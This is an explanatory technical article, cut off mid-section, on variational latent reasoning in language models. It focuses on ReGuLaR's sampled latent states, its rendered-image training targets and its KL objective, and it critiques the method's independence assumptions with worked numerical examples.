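# Variational latent reasoning in language models: sampled latent states in place of written chain-of-thought

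## Written reasoning, latent reasoning and variational inference

Variational latent reasoning trains a language model to solve multi-step problems without writing the steps down. Before it answers, the model randomly samples a short sequence of continuous vectors from probability distributions learned in training, and uses these vectors in place of written reasoning. The approach combines latent reasoning, in which a model's intermediate steps take place in its internal vectors instead of in text, with variational inference, a standard technique for training models that contain unobserved random quantities. In *ReGuLaR*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe their system as the first, to their knowledge, to treat latent reasoning in this way.

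A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts one token, appends it to the text and predicts the next. When a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, the steps are called an explicit chain-of-thought (CoT). Some models write a CoT because the prompt asks for one, others because their developers trained them on worked solutions. *Think Silently, Think Fast* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from school arithmetic that is used throughout. A set of 7 spoons costs 21 dollars; what would 5 spoons cost if the shop sold them singly? The reasoning supplied with the problem has two steps, 21/7 = 3 and 5\*3 = 15, and the answer is 15.

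A written chain has a probability that anyone with access to the model can compute. For a question $x$ and steps $s_1, \dots, s_M$, *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives it as a product:

$$p(s_1,\dots,s_M \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{M} p(s_k \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{k-1}).$$

In the spoons example, this is the probability of writing 21/7 = 3 after the question, times the probability of writing 5\*3 = 15 after the question and the first step.

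The drawback of written reasoning is the time and computation it takes, since every token needs its own pass through the network. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, timed a Llama model with about one billion parameters on arithmetic problems. It took 0.16 seconds per problem when it answered directly, 0.73 seconds when it wrote its reasoning as equations of about 25 tokens, and 1.62 seconds when it reasoned in full sentences. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, add that a model spends nearly the same computation on every token, although most tokens only keep the prose fluent and a few require planning.

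Most of the work in this field trains on GSM8K-Aug, the dataset that the spoons problem comes from. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*. They used GPT-4 to expand the training set of an older dataset, GSM8K, to about 385,000 problems. The reasoning in GSM8K-Aug is written as bare equations and averages 20 tokens. A companion version, GSM8K-Aug-NL, keeps the explanations in English and averages 49 tokens.

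### Feeding a hidden state back as input

At each position, a language model converts the current token into a vector, its embedding, and passes it through the layers of the network. The final layer outputs another vector, the last hidden state. The language head turns this hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model then picks a token and uses that token's embedding as the next input.

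Hao and colleagues' method, Coconut (short for Chain of Continuous Thought), leaves out the trip through the vocabulary. While the model is in latent mode, its last hidden state becomes the next input directly. Hao and colleagues call such a vector a continuous thought; the neutral term is latent state, with $z_k$ for the $k$-th. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write a recurrence that covers both Coconut and its best-known successor, CODI. In the present notation it reads

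$$z_k = g\big(F_\theta(x, z_1, \dots, z_{k-1})\big),$$

where $F_\theta$ is the network up to its last hidden state. In Coconut $g$ does nothing, and in CODI it is a small trained network.

The training data contain no correct vectors for the model to imitate, so Hao and colleagues replace the written steps in stages. The model first learns from ordinary written chains. At stage $k$, $k \times c$ latent states replace the first $k$ written steps, with $c = 2$ for arithmetic. In the spoons problem, the first stage puts two latent states in place of 21/7 = 3, and the model must still write 5\*3 = 15 and the answer. The next stage replaces the second equation with two more latent states. The training loss covers only the remaining text, so it rewards latent states that help predict what comes later. Hao and colleagues stress that it does not push a latent state to compress the step it replaced.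 Models that went straight to fully latent reasoning, without the stages, did no better than models trained without any reasoning steps.

Shen and colleagues thought the staged schedule was a weakness, because a model can forget at one stage what it learned at an earlier one. CODI replaces it with self-distillation, in which one network serves as both teacher and student. The teacher learns to write the reasoning and the answer. The student receives only the question, produces six latent states, and writes the answer. A third loss term pushes the student's hidden activations in every layer towards the teacher's at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". This is meant to pass on to the student whatever the written reasoning contributed to the teacher's activations at that token. Shen and colleagues drop the last written step from the training chains, since the teacher could otherwise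 copy the result from it. In the spoons example, that would leave only 21/7 = 3.

Both recurrences are deterministic, so the same question always produces the same $z_1$ and then the same $z_2$. Randomness can enter only once the model starts writing its answer. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) says that the model "deterministically populates" the latent positions. In written reasoning, the language head assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at every step. A model might start on the spoons with 21/7 or with 5/7, and each opening has its own probability. Coconut has no counterpart to this in latent mode. Passing a latent state through the language head shows which tokens it resembles, but the resulting probabilities don't affect the next state. Formally, all the probability is on a single point, so it can't be used to estimate how likely another line of reasoning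 was or to sample one.

A common way to raise accuracy with written reasoning is to sample many chains and take a majority vote, or to rank the chains by their probabilities. You, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* that deterministic latent models can do neither. Shen and colleagues list the same limitation for CODI and suggest variational autoencoders as one possible remedy. Hao and colleagues argue that a single latent state can hold several candidate next steps at once, but even if they are right, the candidates are all in one fixed vector and the model has no procedure for sampling one of them.

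The simplest fix is to add noise. You et al. take existing trained models and either switch off random parts of the network on each run or add Gaussian noise to every latent state. In *DLaR*, Luo, Xu et al. (2026) list several other methods and criticize most of them for applying the same amount of noise at every step, however confident the model is. Tan et al.'s system, CoLaR, instead trains a latent head, a small network that reads the model's hidden state and outputs a mean and a spread for the next latent state, so the model learns how much randomness to use. CoLaR fits this head to compressed embeddings of the written reasoning, whereas a variational method derives its training objective from a probability model of how the question, latent states and text are related.

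### Latent-variable models and the evidence lower bound

A latent-variable model explains something observed by means of something unobserved. Let $x$ be the question, $y$ a piece of text that the model should produce, and $z$ a hidden vector. The model first draws $z$ from a distribution $p(z \mid x)$ and then produces $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x, z)$. Since nobody observes $z$, the probability of the text is an average over every value $z$ might have taken:

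$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)\, dz.$$

The distribution $p(z \mid x)$ is the prior, because it describes $z$ before anyone has looked at $y$. Once $y$ is known, some values of $z$ become more plausible than others, and Bayes' rule gives the updated distribution, the posterior:

$$p(z \mid x, y) = \frac{p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}.$$

Training should make $p(y \mid x)$ large for the texts in the data. With a vector of a thousand or more dimensions and a neural network inside the integral, no one can compute it, and the posterior is out of reach too because the same integral stands in its denominator. Variational inference works around this with a helper distribution $q(z)$ that is easy to sample from. The derivation takes three lines:

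$$
\begin{aligned}
\log p(y \mid x) &= \log \int q(z)\, \frac{p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)}{q(z)}\, dz \\
&\ge \int q(z) \log \frac{p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)}{q(z)}\, dz \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line multiplies and divides by $q(z)$. The second applies Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs. (The average of 1 and 9 is 5, whose natural log is 1.61; the average of their logs is 1.10.) The third line rearranges the terms. The result is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, a computable quantity that never exceeds the log-probability one wants to maximise. Its first term is large when values of $z$ drawn from $q$ make the text likely. The second term penalises differences between $q$ and the prior.

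That penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \int q(z) \log \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\, dz,$$

which is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. It is asymmetric, so the order of its arguments matters. Take two normal distributions with mean 0, one with a spread (standard deviation) of 1 and the other with a spread of 2. The divergence of the narrow one from the wide one is 0.32, and in the other direction it is 0.81. The penalty is heavier when $q$ puts probability where $p$ has little.

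The bound falls short of $\log p(y \mid x)$ by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid x, y))$, the divergence of the helper $q$ from the true posterior. In a toy version of the spoons problem, suppose $z$ has only two values. Under the first, which has prior probability 0.6, the model works from the price of a single spoon and answers 15 with probability 0.9. Under the second, which has prior probability 0.4, it fails to divide and answers 15 with probability 0.1. Then $p(y \mid x) = 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58$, and its log is −0.54. Using the prior as the helper gives a bound of −0.98. Using the posterior, which puts probability 0.93 on the first value, gives a bound of −0.54, with no shortfall.

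One practical obstacle remains. Training adjusts the network by differentiating the objective, and a raw random draw has no derivative with respect to the mean and spread it came from. The reparameterisation trick, which Wang and colleagues take from Kingma and Welling's 2014 work on variational autoencoders, moves the randomness elsewhere:

$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

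Here $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ is the spread, $\epsilon$ is a vector of standard normal noise, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. If one entry has mean 0.4 and spread 0.1 and its noise is −1.2, that entry of $z$ is 0.28. With the noise held fixed, $z$ is an ordinary function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. A change in the mean moves $z$ by the same amount, and a change in the spread moves it by $\epsilon$ times as much, so the training signal can flow back through the draw to the latent head.

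For latent reasoning, we divide the written chain into reasoning segments and represent each with one latent state. In the spoons problem, the segments are $R_1$, the equation 21/7 = 3, and $R_2$, the equation 5\*3 = 15, with latent states $z_1$ and $z_2$. There are two distributions over each $z_k$, and their names vary across papers. Usually, the distribution that depends on the question alone is called the prior, and the one that has access to the text is called the posterior. Wang and colleagues reverse these names because the question-based distribution takes the place of the helper $q$ in their bound, so neutral names are less confusing.

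| | Question-conditioned distribution | Text-conditioned distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the question | Yes, and on earlier latent states | Not necessarily |
| Depends on the reasoning text | No | Yes, on segment $R_k$ |
| In use at inference | Yes | No |
| Standard name | Prior | Posterior |
| Name in ReGuLaR | Posterior | Prior |

Two distributions over latent states are necessary because written solutions are available only in training. The text-conditioned distribution carries information from the written steps, and a KL term brings it and the question-conditioned distribution closer together. When the model faces a new question, it has no written solution, so it must draw its latent states from the question-conditioned distribution.

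### When the written trace is the latent variable

Other work applies the same mathematics to reasoning written in words. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, treat the chain-of-thought as the hidden variable $z$. Since $z$ is then a string of tokens, the integral becomes a sum over all possible strings. They fine-tune a language model to sample from the posterior, which means writing chains that lead from a given question to a given answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, derive an ELBO for written traces, using a helper distribution that generates traces with a correct answer given as a hint.

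Models trained this way still write out all their reasoning, so a person can read it and the user still pays for every token. Hu and colleagues can also use an ordinary language model as their prior, because it already assigns a probability to any string. No pretrained model comes with a distribution over the continuous vectors that replace sentences in latent reasoning, so researchers have to choose its form and decide what a latent state should contain without any examples in the data.

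### Test sets and measures

Nearly all the experiments use mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers usually train a model on GSM8K-Aug, test it on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, and then test it without further training on three related sets. GSM-Hard replaces numbers in the GSM8K test problems with much larger ones, even when the result is unrealistic. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she bakes muffins with 4,933,828 of them, and the correct daily income is −9,867,630 dollars. A model can therefore understand the problem and still fail on the multiplication. SVAMP has 1,000 elementary problems, with variations designed to catch models that react to surface patterns; one asks about bananas and mentions oranges only as a distraction. MultiArith contains short problems of several steps, with 600 problems in Tan and colleagues' and Wang and colleagues'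 versions and 500 in Shen and colleagues'.

Two harder datasets, MATH and AQUA-RAT, require separate training. MATH has 12,500 competition problems in subjects such as algebra, geometry and number theory. Tan and colleagues use 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. AQUA-RAT has about 100,000 algebraic word problems, each with an explanation in English. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning chains in GSM8K and GSM8K-Aug, the field's standard datasets, are overly simple, which may limit what researchers can learn from them about advanced reasoning.

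Papers usually report accuracy and reasoning length. Accuracy is the percentage of problems with a correct final answer. It doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning, so a lucky guess counts as correct. A model that samples its latent states can score differently on each run, so Wang and colleagues average five runs with different random seeds. Reasoning length is the average number of tokens or latent states that a model produces before its answer. It doesn't directly measure time, because reading the question and writing the answer take just as long when the reasoning is shorter.

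Papers also count steps differently, so differences of a step or two between them may come only from the counting. CODI always uses six latent states. Wang and colleagues report this as a length of 6, while Shen and colleagues report 8 because they include the two markers that open and close the latent stretch. Hao and colleagues report 8.2 tokens for Coconut, which also uses six latent states, and 2.2 for a model that does no reasoning, so their figures evidently include the answer.

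## How the ReGuLaR model samples and trains its latent states

ReGuLaR (Rendered CoT-Guided variational Latent Reasoning) assigns one latent state to each reasoning segment and gives each state its own normal distribution. It computes the training target for that distribution from a picture of the segment's text. Wang and colleagues, at Renmin University of China and DP Technology, posted the paper and published their code on 30 January 2026. The website of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, lists the work under a shorter title, *Variational Latent Reasoning Guided by Rendered Chain-of-Thought*. The listing doesn't include a track or workshop, so it doesn't show what kind of peer review the paper passed.

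### Sampling latent states and stopping

Like CoLaR, ReGuLaR adds a latent head to an ordinary language model. Once the network has read the question, the latent head takes its last hidden state and outputs two vectors, a mean $\mu_k$ and the logarithm of a spread, $\log \sigma_k$. It outputs the logarithm because a spread has to be positive while a network's raw output can be any number. A raw output of −0.223, for example, gives a spread of 0.8. The two vectors define the question-conditioned distribution:

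$$q_\phi(z_k \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{k-1}) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_k, \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_k^2)\big).$$

Here $\phi$ stands for all the model's parameters outside the language head, and "diag" means the noise in each entry of the vector is independent of the noise in the others. In the main experiments, the hidden state has 2,048 entries, so the latent head outputs 4,096 numbers at each step.

The model draws $z_k$ from this distribution with the reparameterisation trick. The language head takes $z_k$ as input instead of the usual last hidden state, and the model samples one token from the head's output. If that token is an end-of-reasoning marker, the latent phase ends. Otherwise $z_k$ becomes the next input embedding, and the network runs again to produce the next mean and spread. At inference, the model uses the sampled token only to determine when to stop reasoning.

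In the spoons problem, a run might go as follows. The model reads the question and draws $z_1$, from which the language head samples "21". That isn't the end marker, so $z_1$ becomes the next input. The second pass yields $z_2$, from which the language head samples "15", so $z_2$ becomes an input too. The third pass yields $z_3$, from which the language head samples the end marker, so the model discards $z_3$ and writes its answer with the question, $z_1$ and $z_2$ as context. If the end marker never appears, the latent steps stop at a set maximum.

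Wang and colleagues generate the answer using nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. At each position, the model keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.9, then samples from those. Each run therefore has randomness in the noise of each latent state, the token that determines whether to stop, and the answer tokens. Two runs on the same question can differ in both the number and the values of their latent states.

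Each latent state requires its own pass through the network, as a written token does, so the model reduces computation by using fewer latent states than a written chain-of-thought has tokens.

### Turning a reasoning segment into a training target

The text-conditioned distribution is the latent head's training target. Wang and colleagues split each written chain into non-overlapping segments that together cover all of it. In the main experiments each sentence is a segment, which gives one latent state per equation in GSM8K-Aug.

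They then draw each segment as an image. The text is black on white, in 9-point Verdana with tight line spacing. The page is A4 at 72 dots per inch, and the software crops it to the text. At that resolution a point is one pixel, so the letters are less than ten pixels tall. The settings come from Glyph, a system by Cheng and colleagues (2025) that feeds long texts to models as images.

The next component is the image encoder of DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads text from pictures of documents. The encoder has one vision network with 80 million parameters that processes small windows of the image for fine detail, and another with 300 million that relates all parts of the image to one another. A compressor between them reduces the amount of data sixteenfold. In its smallest mode, which ReGuLaR uses, the encoder resizes the image to 512 by 512 pixels and outputs 64 visual tokens, each a vector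 of 1,280 numbers.

Wang and colleagues average the 64 visual tokens into a single vector $v_k$. An adapter, which is another small trained network, maps this vector from 1,280 entries to the 2,048 that the language model uses. With $e_{k,1}, \dots, e_{k,64}$ for the visual tokens of segment $R_k$ and $g_\gamma$ for the adapter, the full recipe is

$$v_k = \frac{1}{64} \sum_{t=1}^{64} e_{k,t}, \qquad \hat{z}_k = g_\gamma(v_k), \qquad p_\gamma(z_k \mid R_k) = \mathcal{N}(\hat{z}_k, I).$$

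The last expression is the text-conditioned distribution. Its mean is the adapter's output, and its standard deviation is 1 in every entry for every segment, so only the mean depends on the text.

Wang and colleagues chose images in response to CoLaR, which builds its targets from the embeddings of the written tokens. CoLaR groups the tokens by count, regardless of where an equation begins or ends, and adds up the embeddings in each group. Wang and colleagues object that the grouping is arbitrary and that adding embeddings loses information. For instance, 21/7 and 7/21 contain the same tokens and so have the same sum. An image shows where each digit is, and the encoder's output can reflect that. They also cite DeepSeek-OCR and similar systems as evidence that a few visual tokens can hold a lot of text. Images can also include more than text. For a chemistry task, they place a drawing of the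 molecule above the written reasoning.

The evidence from document reading applies only partly to ReGuLaR. An image saves space when the encoder turns a page into far fewer visual tokens than the page has text tokens. In Tan and colleagues' tests, a whole written chain for a GSM8K-Aug problem averaged 25.6 text tokens, so 64 visual tokens for a single equation take more space than the text. ReGuLaR compresses the equation by averaging those visual tokens into one vector, and Wang and colleagues don't measure how much of the text can be recovered from it. They describe the rendering as lossless, which is plausible for the image but doesn't extend to the averaged vector. Their direct evidence for using images is an ablation in which targets made from pooled text-token embeddings led to lower accuracy than targets made from images.

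*Render-of-Thought*, another framework from January 2026, also turns written reasoning steps into images. It uses the frozen vision encoders of existing vision-language models as anchors for the latent states. Part of the motivation is oversight, because people have difficulty tracing a model's rationale or diagnosing its logical errors when nothing explicitly constrains the latent vectors.

ReGuLaR doesn't need images, the encoder or the adapter at inference, because the target $\hat{z}_k$ appears only in the training loss. The renderer and encoder never change, so Wang and colleagues' code runs both over the dataset once, before training, and stores one vector per segment. Of the three, only the adapter has to run during training.

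### The objective and the training loop

Let $a_1, \dots, a_L$ be the tokens of the answer and $Z$ the whole sequence of latent states. Training maximises

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(a_i \mid x, Z, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})\big]
+ \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{r \in R_k} \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\psi(r \mid z_k)\big] \\
&\qquad - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z_k \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{k-1}) \,\|\, p_\gamma(z_k \mid R_k)\big),
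\end{aligned}
$$

where the averages are over latent states drawn from the question-conditioned distribution and $\psi$ stands for the parameters of the language head. In the code the signs are reversed, so that the optimiser minimises an answer loss, a reconstruction loss and a KL term.

The answer loss penalizes the model for giving the correct answer low probability, as usual, but the answer follows latent states instead of written reasoning. Its gradient flows back through every latent state to the latent head.

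The reconstruction loss measures how well the language head can predict a segment's tokens from its latent state alone. Each latent state produces one probability distribution over the vocabulary, which is used to predict every token in the segment. If 21/7 = 3 consists of the five tokens 21, /, 7, = and 3, the best possible distribution gives each of them a probability of 0.2, for an average loss of log 5, or 1.61. The loss doesn't depend on the order of the tokens.

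The KL term pulls the question-conditioned distribution towards the text-conditioned one. In variational autoencoder terms, the network with its latent head is the encoder and the language head is the decoder. ReGuLaR's encoder takes only the question as input, whereas a standard encoder takes the data that the decoder must reconstruct. Information about the reasoning text reaches ReGuLaR's encoder through the losses.

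Wang and colleagues derive the objective from a bound in which the text-conditioned distribution for each token depends only on the part of the segment that precedes it. They then condition it on the whole segment instead, arguing that a latent state should cover its entire segment anyway and that the original version would require a separate KL calculation for every token. With this change, the objective may no longer be a lower bound, but training works the same either way.

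For each problem, training proceeds in these steps:

1. The adapter converts the stored image vector of segment $k$ into the target $\hat{z}_k$.
2. The network reads the question and the latent states drawn so far, and the latent head outputs $\mu_k$ and $\log \sigma_k$.
3. The model draws $z_k$ and adds it to the sequence.
4. The program picks one token at random from the segment and computes its reconstruction loss, then adds the KL term for that segment.
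5. After the last segment, the program computes the answer loss with all latent states in place, adds everything up and updates the trainable parts.

The formula sums the reconstruction loss over all tokens of a segment, but the fourth step uses only one random token. On average, this gives the sum divided by the number of tokens, so the reconstruction loss has a fifth of the formula's weight for a five-token equation and much less for a long English sentence. In CoLaR, Tan and colleagues use the same shortcut to train a language head on a whole group of tokens, although the head is built to predict a single token.

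At step $k$ of training, the network reads latent states it has already sampled, as it will at inference, and never the written reasoning. It therefore learns to handle its own noise and mistakes, but the steps have to run one after another. CoLaR instead reads the compressed embeddings of the written chain during this stage of training, so it can process all positions in parallel.

How the model learns to stop is less clear. At inference, the language head should sample the end marker from an extra latent state after the last segment, but the loop in the published training algorithm ends with the last segment and never draws that state. Wang and colleagues' diagram shows a marker of three hash signs where the model switches from latent states to the answer. If the answers in the training data begin with that marker, the answer loss would teach the network to produce it, although from a hidden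 state rather than from a latent state as in the inference algorithm. This reading would fit an ablation in which models trained without the reconstruction loss stop after about as many steps as the full model.

### Training set-up

The main experiments use Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about one billion parameters. Wang and colleagues freeze its original weights and train low-rank adaptation (LoRA) modules, which add the product of two much thinner matrices to a weight matrix. The rank, which is the length of the thin matrices' shorter side, is 128, so for a 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix the two thin matrices together have an eighth as many entries as the original. With the scaling parameter set to 32, LoRA multiplies their product by 32/128, or a quarter, before adding it.

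Training updates only the LoRA modules, the latent head and the adapter. The formula for the objective also lists the language head as trainable, but in the actual set-up the language head keeps its pretrained weights unless a LoRA module is attached to it. The latent states must therefore be in a form that an existing language head can decode.

Training uses eight Nvidia A100 processors and the AdamW optimiser, with a weight decay of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.0001 that stays constant after a 1,000-step warm-up. Wang and colleagues describe their five random seeds, 0 to 4, as part of the inference procedure. If the seeds apply only to inference, the confidence intervals in their results would cover the randomness of sampling from a trained model but not differences between training runs.

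### The KL term in numbers

Between two normal distributions the KL divergence has a simple formula. For one entry of the vector, with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ from the latent head and target mean $\hat{z}$ with spread 1, it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{(\mu - \hat{z})^2 + \sigma^2 - 1}{2} - \log \sigma.$$

Suppose the latent head outputs a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.8 for one entry, and the target is 1. The squared distance is 0.25 and the squared spread is 0.64, so the fraction is (0.25 + 0.64 − 1)/2 = −0.055. Subtracting log 0.8, which is −0.223, gives a divergence of about 0.17. The divergence for the whole vector is the sum over all 2,048 entries.

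Wang and colleagues leave out the −1 in the fraction, so their version gives 0.67 for the same numbers. This doesn't affect training, because the −1 is a constant and doesn't change the gradient. But when the two distributions are identical, the KL value in their version is 0.5 per entry, or 1,024 for the whole vector, instead of zero.

ReGuLaR also replaces the first part of the formula with a random estimate, half the squared distance between the sampled latent state and the target. If the noise in the example is 0.5, the sampled value is 0.9 and the whole formula comes to 0.23. If the noise is −1.2, the sampled value is −0.46 and the formula comes to 1.29. The average over many draws is 0.67, so the estimate is noisy but unbiased.

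The sampled version of ReGuLaR's KL term has the same form as a loss in CoLaR that combines a squared error with a bonus for larger spreads. Tan and colleagues choose the weight of that bonus by hand. Setting it to 2 gives ReGuLaR's KL term, up to a constant and an overall factor of one half.

#### Why every spread moves towards 1

The spread $\sigma$ and the mean's distance from the target appear in separate terms of the KL divergence, so wherever the mean is, the divergence is smallest when $\sigma^2/2 - \log \sigma$ is smallest. The derivative of this expression is $\sigma - 1/\sigma$, which is zero only at $\sigma = 1$. At a spread of 0.8 the derivative is −0.45, so a slightly larger spread lowers the divergence. Minimizing the KL term alone would move all 2,048 spreads to 1.

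At that point each latent state is its mean plus a noise vector of 2,048 independent standard normal draws. The length of this vector is close to the square root of 2,048, about 45, and nearly always falls between 43 and 48. Every latent state would thus land about 45 units from the latent head's predicted mean.

Two segments can be told apart even if their targets are much less than 45 units apart, because only the noise along the line between the targets matters, and the noise in any single direction has a standard deviation of 1. An ideal classifier that picks the nearer of two targets errs 16% of the time if they are 2 units apart, and about 0.1% of the time if they are 6 units apart. With 100,000 possible segments whose targets are all 10 units apart, the error rate is still below 3%. Targets of length 7 at right angles to one another are about 10 units apart, and a space of 2,048 dimensions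 has room for a great many that are nearly at right angles. So a latent state can in principle identify its segment even though most of its length is noise, provided the targets are several units apart and the network learns which directions to read.

Smaller spreads lower the answer loss and the reconstruction loss, since noise makes the text harder to predict. But the objective as written leaves little room to reduce the spreads. Halving the spread from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.32 per entry to the KL term, or about 650 over the whole vector. A blind guess among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary has a reconstruction loss of only 11.8, so better reconstruction of a segment could reduce the loss by at most about that much. That would offset halving the spread in a few dozen entries. Moving the means apart doesn't increase the KL term as long as the targets move with them, so most of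 the information has to be in the means.

#### Uncertainty about the next step

Because the target spread is always 1, the KL term also keeps the predicted spread from reflecting uncertainty about the next step. Suppose that for questions like the one about spoons, half the written solutions begin with 21/7, the price of one spoon, and half with 5/7, the fraction of the set, and that the targets for these two openings are 10 units apart. The average KL term is smallest when the predicted mean is at the midpoint, 5 units from each target, and the spread is still 1, so a sample would almost never land near either target. Fitting the same normal distribution by maximum likelihood would widen the spread to 5 along the line between the targets, enough for samples to reach both. The answer and reconstruction losses may push the model's predicted mean away from the midpoint.

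#### What keeps the targets apart

The adapter is trainable and appears only in the KL term. Its training signal therefore pulls each target towards the latent state that the model drew, and nothing directly rewards it for giving different segments different targets. The KL term is smallest when the adapter outputs the same vector for every segment and the latent head outputs that vector as its mean with a spread of 1. The latent states would then contain no information about the question or the reasoning. This would be posterior collapse, a well-known failure in variational autoencoders.

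In ReGuLaR, the other two losses counteract collapse. They are lower when the latent states help predict the segment's tokens and the answer, so training separates the means for different segments, and the KL term then pulls the adapter's targets toward those means. Wang and colleagues report neither the learned spreads nor the distances between targets, so readers can infer how training balances the KL term against the other losses only indirectly, from the model's accuracy.

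## What the independence assumptions require and what the training objective bounds

Wang and colleagues present ReGuLaR's objective as an evidence lower bound and derive it from one assumption about how a latent state relates to its reasoning segment. This assumption is not enough for the derivation, and the final objective bounds a different quantity from the one the derivation starts with. ReGuLaR can still train well, because an optimiser only needs a differentiable loss, but these problems limit how far anyone can read the trained distributions as probabilities of different lines of reasoning. The objections below without a cited source are inferences from the paper's equations, not published criticisms.

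### The two-part assumption

Wang and colleagues want the latent states to hold the same information as the written chain, with $z_k$ standing for segment $R_k$. Write $R \setminus R_k$ for the chain without that segment, and $\perp$ for "is independent of". Their Assumption 1 then reads

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{(i)}\quad & r \perp (x,\, R \setminus R_k) \mid z_k \quad \text{for every token } r \in R_k, \\
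\text{(ii)}\quad & z_k \perp (x,\, R \setminus R_k) \mid R_k.
\end{aligned}
$$

Under part (i), the question and the other segments provide no further information about a token in $z_k$'s segment once $z_k$ is known. Under part (ii), they also provide none about $z_k$ once the segment's text is known.

In the spoons problem, part (i) requires $z_2$ to hold everything used to write 5\*3 = 15, including the 5 from the question and the 3 from the first step. Part (ii) bars $z_2$ from holding anything else about the problem, such as the fact that the numbers are prices. The answer loss has no such restriction and rewards any content in a latent state that helps with the answer, including information for later steps.

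The two parts also conflict. Suppose that after one question, 90% of solutions continue with 21/7 = 3 and 10% with a step that begins 5/7, while after another question the shares are reversed. A latent state halfway between the two targets fits both steps equally well, so which step is more likely still depends on the question, and part (i) fails. Such states can always occur because a normal distribution has some density everywhere. If part (i) applies to the segment's tokens jointly, both parts can hold exactly only if the segment doesn't depend on the question.

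They can nearly hold if the targets are far apart. With targets 10 units apart, a latent state at its own target favours its own segment by a factor of $e^{50}$, and the answers to the two questions above differ by a factor of only 81. The assumption is a fair approximation when each latent state identifies its segment almost without error, and a poor one when the text-conditioned distributions overlap. Wang and colleagues don't report which case applies to the trained model.

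### From one token to a lower bound

The derivation starts with the quantity that an ordinary model learns in explicit chain-of-thought, the probability of the next token. Let $r$ be the $i$-th token of the chain and the $j$-th token of its segment $R_k$. The chain before it is $R_{<i}$, and the part of its own segment before it is $R_{k,<j}$. Wang and colleagues write, as their equation 5,

$$
\begin{aligned}
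p(r \mid x, R_{<i}) &= \int p(r \mid z_k, x, R_{<i})\; p(z_k \mid x, R_{<i})\, dz_k \\
&= \int p_\psi(r \mid z_k)\; p_\gamma(z_k \mid R_{k,<j})\, dz_k.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line averages over the possible values of $z_k$ and is true of any random quantity. The second line uses part (i) to replace the left factor and part (ii) to replace the right one, but neither replacement follows from the assumption.

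#### Dropping the earlier tokens of the segment

Take $r$ to be the 7 in 21/7 = 3. The left-hand factor is the probability of 7 given $z_1$, the question and the tokens "21" and "/". Part (i) removes the question from the conditioning but not "21" and "/", because they belong to the same segment as the 7. To drop them, Wang and colleagues must also assume that the tokens of a segment are independent of one another given its latent state.

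That assumption makes the decoder a bag-of-tokens model. The best possible distribution for 21/7 = 3 gives each of the five tokens a probability of 0.2, so the whole equation has a probability of $0.2^5$, or 0.00032. The incorrect equation 7/21 = 3 has the same probability. Fewer than 4% of five-token samples from this distribution would contain each token once, and only one in 120 of those would have them in the right order. A decoder that also read the earlier tokens could give the correct equation a probability close to 1.

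Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately use order-free targets in *RuPLaR*. They turn a step such as 20 \* 1.20 = 24 into a set of probabilities over its tokens, with extra weight on the result in one variant, and train latent states to match it. They report an 11.1% gain in accuracy over existing latent methods on arithmetic problems. Their system has other loss terms too, but the result suggests that a model can learn from targets that don't record token order.

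#### Applying part (ii) to half a segment

Part (ii) concerns a latent state given its whole segment, but the right-hand factor has only the tokens up to $r$. When part of the segment is still unknown, the question matters again, because it affects how the segment is likely to continue. What part (ii) does imply is an average over the possible continuations $c$:

$$
p(z_k \mid x, R_{<i}) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x, R_{<i})\; p(z_k \mid R_{k,<j}, c).
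$$

The question and the earlier steps affect the latent distribution through the mixture weights. If half the solutions to the spoons problem begin with 21/7 and half with 5/7, then before the first token the distribution of $z_1$ should be an equal mixture of the text-conditioned distributions for the two steps.

Wang and colleagues' version has no such weights. At the first token of a segment, $R_{k,<j}$ is empty, so $p_\gamma$ and the probability of the first token are the same for every problem. Suppose "21" begins 1% of all segments in the training data but half of the solutions to the spoons problem. A distribution that can't depend on the question does best by giving "21" a probability of 1%, so its log-probability on the spoons problem is −4.6, compared with −0.69 for a probability of one half. Similarly, the first token of the second segment can't depend on the result of the first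 step.

#### Introducing the question-conditioned distribution

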